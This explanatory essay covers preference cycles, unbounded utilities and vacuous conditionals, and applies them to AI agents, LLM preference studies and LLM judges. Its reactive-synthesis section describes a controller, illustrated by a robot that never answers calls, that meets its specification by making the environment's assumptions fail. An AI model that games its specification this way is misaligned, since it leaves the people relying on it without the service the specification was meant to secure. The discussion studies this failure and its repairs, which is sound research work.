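- No point is a median in every direction. (Such a point would have at least half of the ideal points on or to each side of every line through it, or every plane in higher dimensions.)

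Then a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In a later paper, McKelvey extended the result beyond preferences based on distance.

For example, suppose three residents vote on where to put the robot's charging station, and each wants it near their own door. Jon's door is 60 metres east of Ines's, and Kim's is 60 metres north of it. The table gives each site's position relative to Ines's door and its distance in metres from each resident's door.

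| Site | Position | Ines | Jon | Kim | Who votes to move here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20 east, 20 north | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| 1 | 39 east, 39 north | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Jon, Kim |
| 2 | 38 west, 39 north | 54.5 | 105.5 | 43.4 | Ines, Kim |
| 3 | 20 east, 97 north | 99.0 | 104.9 | 42.1 | Jon, Kim |
| 4 | 20 east, 96 south | 98.1 | 104.0 | 157.3 | Ines, Jon |
| 5 | 155 east, 39 north | 159.8 | 102.7 | 156.4 | Jon, Kim |

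Each proposal moves the station almost to the mirror image of its previous site across the line through two of the doors. An exact mirror image would leave the station's distance from each of those doors unchanged, so stopping slightly short brings it a little closer to both. In each vote, the proposed site is less than 1.5 metres closer for two residents and at least 26 metres farther for the third.

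All three residents prefer the starting point to site 5, yet transitivity implies that site 5 is better. By McKelvey's theorem, transitivity would eventually make every site tie with every other.

If the three doors were in a straight line, the middle door would be a median in every direction and no site could beat it. The residents could also choose the site with the smallest total distance to the doors. This rule can't produce a cycle because it gives every site a single number, but it requires the residents to agree that a metre matters equally to each of them.

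### The money pump

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with stamp A.

| Trade | Stamp she now owns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| none | A | 0 cents |
| A for C | C | 10 cents |
| C for B | B | 20 cents |
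| B for A | A | 30 cents |

She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again. After 300 trades she has paid $30 and still owns stamp A.

The argument assumes that the agent can combine stamps with another good, here money, and that every preferred swap is worth some money to the agent, whatever has happened before. The size of the payments also matters, because if the collector halved her payment at each trade, she would never lose more than 20 cents in total.

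This version also works only if the collector doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will offer exactly the three trades above and will leave as soon as she refuses one. If she reached the last offer, she would accept it, because she prefers A to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and 30 cents poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and only 10 cents poorer. She prefers C to A, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. Philosophers have designed other money pumps that work on agents who look ahead, but these need further assumptions.

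### Whether capable agents must avoid it

Some AI researchers expect advanced systems to avoid money pumps, and infer from this how such systems will behave. Bales reconstructs a *coherence argument* of this kind, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

1. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
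2. Someone can exploit an agent that violates any of these axioms by offering it trades that lead to a guaranteed loss.
3. Advanced AI will be too competent to be exploitable, because developers and competition will select for competence.
4. Advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales rejects step 2 because nobody has found trades that guarantee a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Roughly, continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a benefit. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster. This may be unwise, but the agent removes a risk by paying, so it is not guaranteed to end up worse off.

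He also doubts step 3. Company boards use majority votes despite strong competition, presumably because the resulting cycles do them little harm or voting has other benefits. Anyone exploiting a cycle has to know about it and control the relevant goods, and someone in that position could often use fraud or threats instead. Removing every cycle also takes computation and development effort that could improve the system in other ways.

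An AI with cyclic preferences may even have a reason not to remove the cycle from its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and considers building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which is a worse outcome by the first AI's preferences. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely, but need not make it maximise expected utility fully.

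The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the coherence argument. The theorems about expected utility assume the axioms, and money pumps support the axioms only with extra assumptions about how agents choose. He mainly disputes the completeness axiom.

An agent with a gap in its preferences behaves differently from one that sees a tie. If two options tie, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other, but with a gap, the two can remain unranked. For example, charging the battery improves D–– (only the parcel succeeds) to D–C, but the robot's goals still don't rank D–C against –VC (only the parcel fails).

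This seems to allow a money pump. The robot could switch from a plan that leads to D–C to one that leads to –VC, and then to one that leads to D––, without ever choosing something it considers worse than its current plan. It would end up with D––, which is worse than D–C. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. A robot that has given up D–C would therefore refuse D––. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it has none between D–– and –VC.

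The policy would also stop the stamp collector, but it would make her act against her own preference. Once she has given up A for C, it forbids her to take B, because B is worse than A, even though she prefers B to C. Thornley's defence therefore works for gaps but not for cycles, and it assumes that strict preferences are transitive. He adds, however, that the best-developed money pumps against intransitive preferences assume completeness, so they don't show that an agent with gaps must be transitive.

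Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour. Thornley's policy also requires an agent to remember which options it has turned down, and a designer can't assume that it will.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

Machine-learning systems usually turn comparisons into numbers by fitting a model instead of applying transitivity. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option one score, and the difference between two scores fixes the odds that one option beats the other:

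probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually models preferences by giving each option a single score, which can't represent a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C.

Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 90 times, B beats C 90 times and C beats A 90 times. The best-fitting scores are then all equal.

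1. Each option wins 90 comparisons against one rival and 10 against the other, so it wins 100 out of 200.
2. In the best fit (by maximum likelihood), each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Its two predicted winning probabilities must therefore add up to 1.
3. Suppose the scores are not all equal, and consider an option with the highest score. It has at least a 50% chance against each rival and more than 50% against at least one, so its probabilities add up to more than 1.
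4. This contradicts step 2, so all three scores are equal.

The fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, whether the judge has strong opinions or tosses a coin. Fitting scores therefore produces the same tie as assuming transitivity.

If the cycle is uneven, the fit gives a definite ranking that contradicts some of the data. Suppose C beats A only 60 times out of 100 and the other results stay the same. The scores then rank A above B and B above C, and the model predicts that A beats C about 70% of the time, although A won only 40%. A system trained to maximise this score will prefer A to C, against the majority of judgements.

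### Cycles in language models' choices

The best-known evidence that language models' preferences are mostly transitive comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

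They then sampled groups of three outcomes and measured how often the models' preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices across three pairs are cycles.

They also fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around its own average, by an amount that can differ between outcomes. It fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports that the seven models it tested passed transitivity checks.

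A program that applies transitivity to the raw choices can go wrong even when cycles are very rare. Suppose a model ranks all 500 outcomes perfectly, except that it picks the worst over the best. Only 498 of the 20,708,500 possible groups of three are then cycles, about 0.0024%. But the choices form a chain from the best outcome through all the others to the worst and back to the best, so transitivity makes all 500 tie. A fitted utility function would barely change, because the fit treats a single odd choice as noise.

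One of several criticisms of the measurements concerns the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" would be scored as indifferent once the results from the two orders are combined. The model may in fact be indifferent, since a person choosing between equally good things might also always take the first, but its answers could equally reflect a habit unrelated to the outcomes.

Another criticism is that the models only had to state a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. Each model saw 900 pairs of Quora-style questions, and more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67).

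However, several models strongly favoured one position. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, where there was no clear evidence of a trend across the 13 remaining models. Wang and colleagues consider the results for all the models more representative, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable for predicting how a model will choose, but less so for judging whether it has stable values.

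*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) has models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, an approach it contrasts with that of Mazeika and colleagues. The preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* presents the most direct challenge to a single utility function. The study tested seven open-weight models on which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings. In the car task, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

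Their general result uses a stricter test than a search for cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the higher of the other two win rates. For example, results of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 65% for A over C fail this test without forming a cycle. The models failed it significantly more often than would be expected from a single ranking with identically distributed noise, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

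This doesn't automatically refute the Thurstonian fit, because that model lets the noise differ between outcomes and can produce such failures too. But the model can't reproduce a cycle like the one in the car task, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

The researchers explain the failures as the result of a vote among several consistent rankings inside one model, much like the board's vote. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car task, whereas DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five.

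A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also produced multiple rankings of city populations, placing Denver third in two of them and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about a fact. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture and that they have not independently confirmed the rankings.

### Cycles in language models used as judges

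Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests such judges with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, changing the baseline can change the ranking.

Judge models compared three models' answers to the same instructions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 20.9% to 22.9%, however different the three models were. Both judges are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

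When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked, although the sizes of the wins were not perfectly consistent with one another. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per model works well here because the cycles on individual instructions mostly disappear in the average. It would work less well for choosing the best answer to one instruction, where any cycle remains.

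Changing the judge's instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement, and proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

### Methods that keep the cycle

Another approach is to represent the cycle instead of forcing it into one set of scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes separating the transitive part of a preference from the cyclic part. A simple version takes the log-odds for each pair and subtracts the difference between the two options' best-fitting scores, which leaves the cyclic part. For the even cycle above, the scores are all zero, so the entire preference of about 2.2 for each pair is cyclic. In the uneven cycle, A scores 0.6 more than B and B scores 0.6 more than C, but a cyclic part of 1.6 remains for each pair. The designer can then see how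 much of the data the scores leave out.

An agent that keeps the cycle still has to choose an answer. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model learns to give answers that no alternative would beat more than half the time on average. In the even cycle, the model chooses A, B and C with equal probability. In the uneven one, it chooses A and C with probability 4/9 each and B with probability 1/9, whereas Bradley–Terry scores would always favour A. Choosing at random preserves all the comparisons, but the agent may give a different answer each time someone asks. A designer who wants the same answer every time has to decide which of the three comparisons to overrule.

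## Utilities without an upper or lower bound

A utility function rules out preference cycles, but it can still fail to rank an agent's actions if the agent is uncertain about their results and nothing limits how good or bad those results could be.

*Expected utility*, the standard measure of an uncertain action's value, is the sum of probability × utility over the action's possible outcomes. It is the same kind of average as Jeffrey's desirability. With finitely many outcomes, the sum is always finite. With infinitely many, it is still finite if all the utilities lie between two fixed limits, because their average lies between the same limits. Without such limits, the sum can be infinite or undefined, or can depend on the order in which the agent adds the terms.

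### Infinite totals

In the *St Petersburg gamble*, someone flips a fair coin until it comes up heads. The gamble pays 2 units of utility if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and 2ⁿ on flip n. Its expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A one-in-a-thousand chance of playing is worth 1/1000 + 1/1000 + 1/1000 + …, which is also infinite. If the delivery robot breaks the vase on its way to the game, it loses 6 however the coin lands, but infinity minus 6 is still infinity. The robot's expected utility is therefore the same whether it goes carefully, goes carelessly, or stays at home with a tiny chance of an invitation.

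Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no value is right for the gamble, so the infinite total can't be replaced with a more informative one. A version of the game that stops after n flips, and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then, is worth exactly n. The full gamble is better than every such version, so any finite price for it is too low. But the gamble always pays a finite amount, so it would be better to keep something worth more than every finite amount, such as a priceless artwork, than to exchange it for the gamble. Any price above every finite amount is therefore too high.

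### Mixed strategies in Pascal's wager

A single infinite prize causes the same kind of tie. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a rational person should "wager for God", meaning live in a way that fosters belief. If God exists with some positive probability p and rewards believers infinitely, wagering for God has infinite expected utility (p × ∞ plus a finite amount), while wagering against God has only finite expected utility.

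*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) develops an objection by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff that holds even if all of Pascal's premises are true. Suppose you flip a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this *mixed strategy* is half of infinity plus a finite amount, which is still infinite. The same is true if you wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected utility, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another. For an AI agent with one infinitely valuable goal, any action that left some chance of reaching the goal would likewise have the same expected utility as the best plan for reaching it.

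George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the action most likely to win the prize. This works for Pascal but adds a principle he didn't use. Hájek considers measuring the prize in *surreal numbers*, a number system invented by John Conway in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole, so the coin strategy is worse than wagering for God outright. However, adding 1 to an infinite surreal number makes it larger, whereas Pascal held that nothing could be better than salvation. Surreal numbers also don't solve the problem with the St Petersburg gamble, because Russell and Isaacs' argument about prices applies to any scale of values, however many infinite numbers it includes.

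### Totals that depend on the order of addition

Now suppose the gamble has utility 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on flip n and n is odd, and −2ⁿ if n is even. The expected utility is then the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose partial sums alternate between 1 and 0. Weighted by probability, the gains add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the expected utility is undefined.

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a subtler case, the *Pasadena game*, in *Vexing expectations* (2004). Its gains and losses also alternate, but they grow more slowly.

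| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ/n, negative if n is even | 1/n, negative if n is even |

Added from top to bottom, the last column approaches about 0.69. But its total changes if we add the same numbers in a different order:

- Two gains, then one loss: (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + … ≈ 1.04
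- One gain, then four losses: (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8) + (1/3 − 1/10 − …) + … = 0
- One gain, then five losses: (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 − 1/10) + (1/3 − 1/12 − …) + … ≈ −0.11

The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so we can reach any total by adding gains until we are above it, then losses until we are below it, and so on, using each number exactly once. Two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can therefore disagree about whether to play because they add up the outcomes in different orders.

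The payoffs and their probabilities don't determine a natural order to use, though the order of the flips may seem like one. A single spin of a wheel could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and the sections of a wheel have no natural first or last.

The usual axioms of decision theory don't determine the value of the Pasadena game. In the *Altadena game*, every payoff is 1 higher than in the Pasadena game, so it is plainly better. Yet *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for these two games and the St Petersburg gamble are consistent with the axioms. An agent could therefore satisfy the axioms while valuing the Pasadena game above the Altadena game.

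### De Blanc's theorem

Designers can keep an agent away from strange casinos, but an agent with a sufficiently open mind will encounter the same problem everywhere. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions from an unknown environment. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. A program can also calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities, for instance 1/2ⁱ for the environment described by program number i.
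- The agent's utility depends only on its sequence of perceptions.
- The utility function is *computably unbounded*. This means that a program can examine some finite stretches of perceptions and guarantee a minimum utility for each, and that these guaranteed minimums have no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is computably unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

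To see how the proof works, suppose the robot's utility is the number on its delivery counter at midnight, and the counter has room for unlimited digits.

1. List all the programs that calculate a number, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces, ignoring those that never finish. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
2. For each n, some environment matches everything the robot has seen so far, then runs the program that produces B(n) and shows the result on the counter at midnight, whatever the robot does.
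3. The lower limits on the probabilities of these environments shrink at a computable rate. Infinitely often, B(n) is therefore larger than 1 divided by the probability of its environment.
4. In each of those cases, probability times utility is at least 1. The sum has infinitely many terms of this size, so it can't settle on a finite number.

More experience doesn't help the robot. The environments in step 2 agree with all its observations, so observing never makes them less probable.

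De Blanc calls the second assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to supposing that a person cares about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. If the robot's utility is the number of parcels that actually arrive, the theorem doesn't apply. Its expected utility may still not be finite, though, and de Blanc thinks his argument might extend to some utility functions of this sort.

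De Blanc also suggests ruling out some computable environments or using a utility function that no program can compute. One such function gives each sequence of perceptions a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that produces it. This function is unbounded, but its expectation is finite because sequences that need long programs are improbable. A designer would probably struggle to put much of what people want into such a function. De Blanc's simplest suggestion is a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves an earlier version of the theorem for a simpler setting. That version implies that a computable utility function gives convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

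### Principles that unbounded utilities violate

A better way of adding would not be enough to solve the problems these results raise, because several later arguments derive conflicts with basic principles of choice whatever method the agent uses.

Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate St Petersburg gamble, B, in exchange for hers. The taxi costs only $50, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that ticket B has won $16. Since A is worth more to her than any finite amount, she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever B had won, so going was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

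Looking ahead would stop Lin from making this trip, but not from losing money in a variant of the story. This time the other owner will visit her, reveal what A has won, and offer to give her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows she will accept, because B will then seem worth more than whatever A has won. She doesn't want to make that trade now, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have attended and refused.

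Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Suppose we divide the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case and better in at least one, the principle requires it to be better overall. Lin prefers A given any particular result of B, and she prefers B given any particular result of A, so the principle would require each option to be better than the other.

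The same principle for finite lists is central to standard decision theory. Some philosophers reject arguments like Lin's because they think rationality governs each choice separately, so a bad series of choices need not be irrational. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection would equally undermine the argument for the finite principle. So someone who uses sure losses to defend expected utility can't easily dismiss an argument from sure losses here.

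Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a similar short argument in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, such as prizes worth 3, 9, 27 and so on, where getting nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better.

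1. Gamble G offers a 1/2 chance of the first prize, 1/4 of the second, 1/8 of the third, and so on.
2. Replace each prize in G with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble, H, is better than G.
3. Adding up the chances, H offers a 1/2 chance of nothing, 1/4 of the second prize, 1/8 of the third, and so on.
4. H is therefore the same as G except that it has nothing in place of the first prize. So G is better than H, which contradicts step 2.

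This argument doesn't mention expected utility except to describe the prizes, so a cleverer way of summing the series would not escape it.

Someone can value one outcome infinitely more than another and still obey the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who prefers any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park, and considers the park only to break ties. The principle rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last. Bounding utility is therefore sufficient but not necessary to avoid Lin's problem.

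### Restricting beliefs and ignoring small probabilities

Expected utility diverges only when utilities grow too fast relative to how quickly their probabilities shrink. In a comment on Christiano's results, one reader accepts unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. For example, if the chance of winning 2ⁿ units of utility is 1/4ⁿ, the expected utility is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. *Utility need not be bounded* takes a similar approach. It revises the standard axioms to allow unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite games, but leaves some gambles without a value.

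Restricting beliefs in this way works if the designer knows enough about the environment to justify it. But de Blanc's theorem implies that an agent meant to consider every computable environment would have to rule some out, or give them probabilities with no computable lower limit, because of how much would be at stake in them rather than any evidence against them.

Another old idea is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. With a threshold of one in a thousand, only the first nine outcomes of the St Petersburg gamble count, so it is worth 9. With a threshold of one in a million, it is worth 19.

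Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the robot is certain to deliver the parcel but could arrive at any of 2,000 equally likely moments. If each moment counts as a separate outcome, every outcome has a probability below one in a thousand, so the robot ignores every way of succeeding.

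One attempted repair of the rule ignores only the extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. The repaired rule no longer depends on how we divide up the outcomes, but it makes the threshold absurdly important. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. The agent would also accept a gamble whose chance of winning barely passed the threshold, if the prize were big enough.

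### Comparing actions by their differences

An agent can tell which of two actions is better without knowing what either is worth. It can calculate how much better one is than the other in each possible case, then average the differences. The Altadena game always pays 1 more than the Pasadena game on the same coin flips, so the average difference is 1. The same method gives the robot a reason not to break the vase on its way to the St Petersburg gamble.

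The method can't value every difference, however. Lin's two tickets depend on separate coins, so the average difference between them is infinity minus infinity.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that with unbounded utilities, coherent comparisons of this sort can't treat all gambles with the same prizes and probabilities as equally good. We can see why by constructing two new tickets from an ordinary St Petersburg ticket, Z, and one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, ticket A pays 2 and ticket B pays twice what Z pays. If it lands tails, the payouts swap.

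The new tickets, A and B, each have a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on, like Z. But together they always pay 2 more than two copies of Z. If differences add up in the normal way, at least one of A and B must be better than Z, although all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

Comparing policies by their average difference in utility doesn't help de Blanc's agent either. In the environments of his proof, the counter shows the same number whatever the robot does, so these environments cancel out in the comparison. But we can easily change the program so that the robot gets B(n) only if it takes the lift, or only if it takes the stairs. The average difference between lift and stairs then has infinitely many large positive and large negative terms.

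### Discounting and bounding

Discounting later rewards can keep totals finite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments. AIXI's usual value function multiplies each reward by a weight and requires the weights to have a finite sum. If each day's reward is at most 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is never more than 1. This works because it bounds utility. If the possible rewards double every day, the total can be infinite with the same weights.

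The drawback is that the agent cares less about events just because they happen later. With these weights, a vase broken ten days from now matters 1/1,024 as much as one broken today. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that a good life doesn't lose value merely because somebody lives it far away.

A designer can also bound utility directly. For example, a robot could value n deliveries at n ÷ (n + 100), which is always less than 1. Every gamble then has a finite expected utility, and Lin's sure losses disappear.

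Bounds also make proofs about future systems easier. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that design their successors. Without a lower bound on utility, a small chance of a single catastrophic program can drive expected utility to minus infinity, even if the programs' fitness converges to its maximum. If the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, expected utility converges to the average utility at maximum fitness.

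Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who repeatedly offers a dying person ten times as many happy years in exchange for a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. An agent with unbounded utility can end up preferring a tiny chance of a vast reward to any certain good, which Beckstead and Thomas call *recklessness*. Bounding utility prevents this, but the agent then eventually refuses a trade, however large the reward, which they call *timidity*. They prove that any theory with transitive rankings must be reckless or timid.

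Timidity can affect fairly ordinary choices. The robot above values 10,000 deliveries at 0.9901 and a million at 0.9999. It therefore prefers a guaranteed 10,000 deliveries to a 99% chance of a million, which is worth 0.9899.

It also makes choices depend on events that the agent can't influence. Suppose the robot's utility counts everybody's deliveries. If nobody else has delivered anything, the robot's first 100 deliveries add 0.5 to its utility. If others have already made a million, the same 100 add about 0.00000001, so almost any other objective would outweigh them. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that great things that happened in remote galaxies long ago could make helping people today almost worthless.

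Bounded utility doesn't eliminate bets on unlikely possibilities. Suppose the records show a million earlier deliveries, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are forged and no deliveries were made. One delivery that helps only if the records are false is then worth about a thousand times as much as 100 deliveries that help only if they are true. The robot would therefore choose the single delivery, despite being 99.9% sure that the records are true.

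A lower bound seems even harder to defend. It implies that once things are bad enough, making them much worse hardly matters, so an agent would risk enormous further suffering for a small chance of improvement. Beckstead and Thomas point out that additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. But they also consider the conflict between recklessness and dominance a serious problem, and don't claim that unbounded utility is better. When bounded utility gives odd results, they are at least definite choices, which a designer can detect by testing.

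An agent with a bounded utility function may still have no optimal policy. Suppose the robot gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ for delivering the parcel on day n, and 0 if it never delivers. Every policy has an expected utility between 0 and 1, but waiting one more day is always better, and a robot that always waits gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have almost the same utility if they are identical for long enough. The robot's utility function is not continuous, because delivering on day 1,000 and never delivering can look identical for 999 days, yet the first has a utility of almost 1 and the second has a utility of 0.

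## Conditional statements that hold because their condition is false

An agent with finite, well-ordered utilities can still go wrong because of how it handles "if". Classical logic usually represents "if A then B" by the *material conditional*, which is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the conditional is therefore true whatever B is, which logicians call *vacuous truth*.

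Suppose the delivery robot has the rule "if you take the lift, hold the door for residents". A robot that always takes the stairs satisfies this rule, but it also satisfies "if you take the lift, slam the door on residents". The two rules don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the robot doesn't take the lift. Similarly, "if the parcel arrives, the vase is intact" is true in six of the robot's eight outcomes, and in four of those six the parcel never arrives, so a robot that never attempts the delivery satisfies the rule.

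Designers often want a conditional to hold vacuously. "If there is a fire, don't use the lift" should do so on most days. Problems arise when the agent can influence whether the condition is true, or when somebody treats the conditional as information about what *would* happen if the condition were true.

### Making the assumption false

In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer writes a specification and a program builds a controller that satisfies it. The specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees the controller must provide. Hardly any controller works in every environment, so the usual requirement is only "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold".

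In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

They also give a small formal example in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. To adapt it to the robot, let r mean that a resident presses a call button and g mean that the robot answers.

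(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

G means "always", F "eventually", X "in the next step", and W "until, if ever". The formula assumes that the resident will always press again eventually (GF r), but not before the robot has answered the previous press. The guarantee is that the robot answers each press in the next step.

A robot that never answers satisfies the whole formula, as the table shows.

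| What the resident does | Assumption that fails | Does the robot answer every press? |
|---|---|---|
| never presses the button | presses keep coming | yes, vacuously |
| presses, then waits forever | presses keep coming | no |
| presses, then presses again | no new press before an answer | no |

If the robot never answers, the resident can't both keep calling and wait for an answer, so one of the assumptions always fails. A robot that answers every press also satisfies the formula, but nothing in the standard method favours it. Bloem and colleagues point out in a similar example that a tool which also minimises circuit size may exploit this sort of freedom. Here, such a tool could favour the robot that does nothing, because that robot needs only a very small circuit.

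### Repairs that require cooperation

One repair depends on the difference between *safety* properties (something bad never happens) and *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens). A controller breaks a safety property at a definite moment, but there is no moment when it breaks a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which synthesis is efficient, requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. After the first press, the resident has not yet broken a safety assumption, so the robot has to answer.

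This stops working if we change the guarantee from "answer in the next step" to "answer eventually", which is a liveness property. The silent robot then never breaks its guarantee at a definite moment, so it can again leave the resident to break an assumption.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) addresses this by requiring that, at every point, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. The silent robot fails this test after one press. A designer can also look for the danger before building anything, using the method in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) for computing the positions from which a controller can make its safety assumptions false. A stricter check is whether the environment could meet its assumptions whatever the controller did. The button example fails this check even though a good controller exists, so a designer who insisted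 on it would have to rewrite a usable specification.

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) offer a more general repair in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*. They rank controllers by how well they bring about both the assumptions and the guarantees. The best kind can enforce both. A weaker kind enforces the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, and always leaves the environment a way to meet the assumptions. A still weaker kind can enforce neither, but keeps open some course of events in which both hold. Their method builds a controller that achieves the highest available level and moves to a higher one if the environment helps. The robot can't make anyone press the button, but it can answer every press, which leaves the resident free to satisfy both assumptions.

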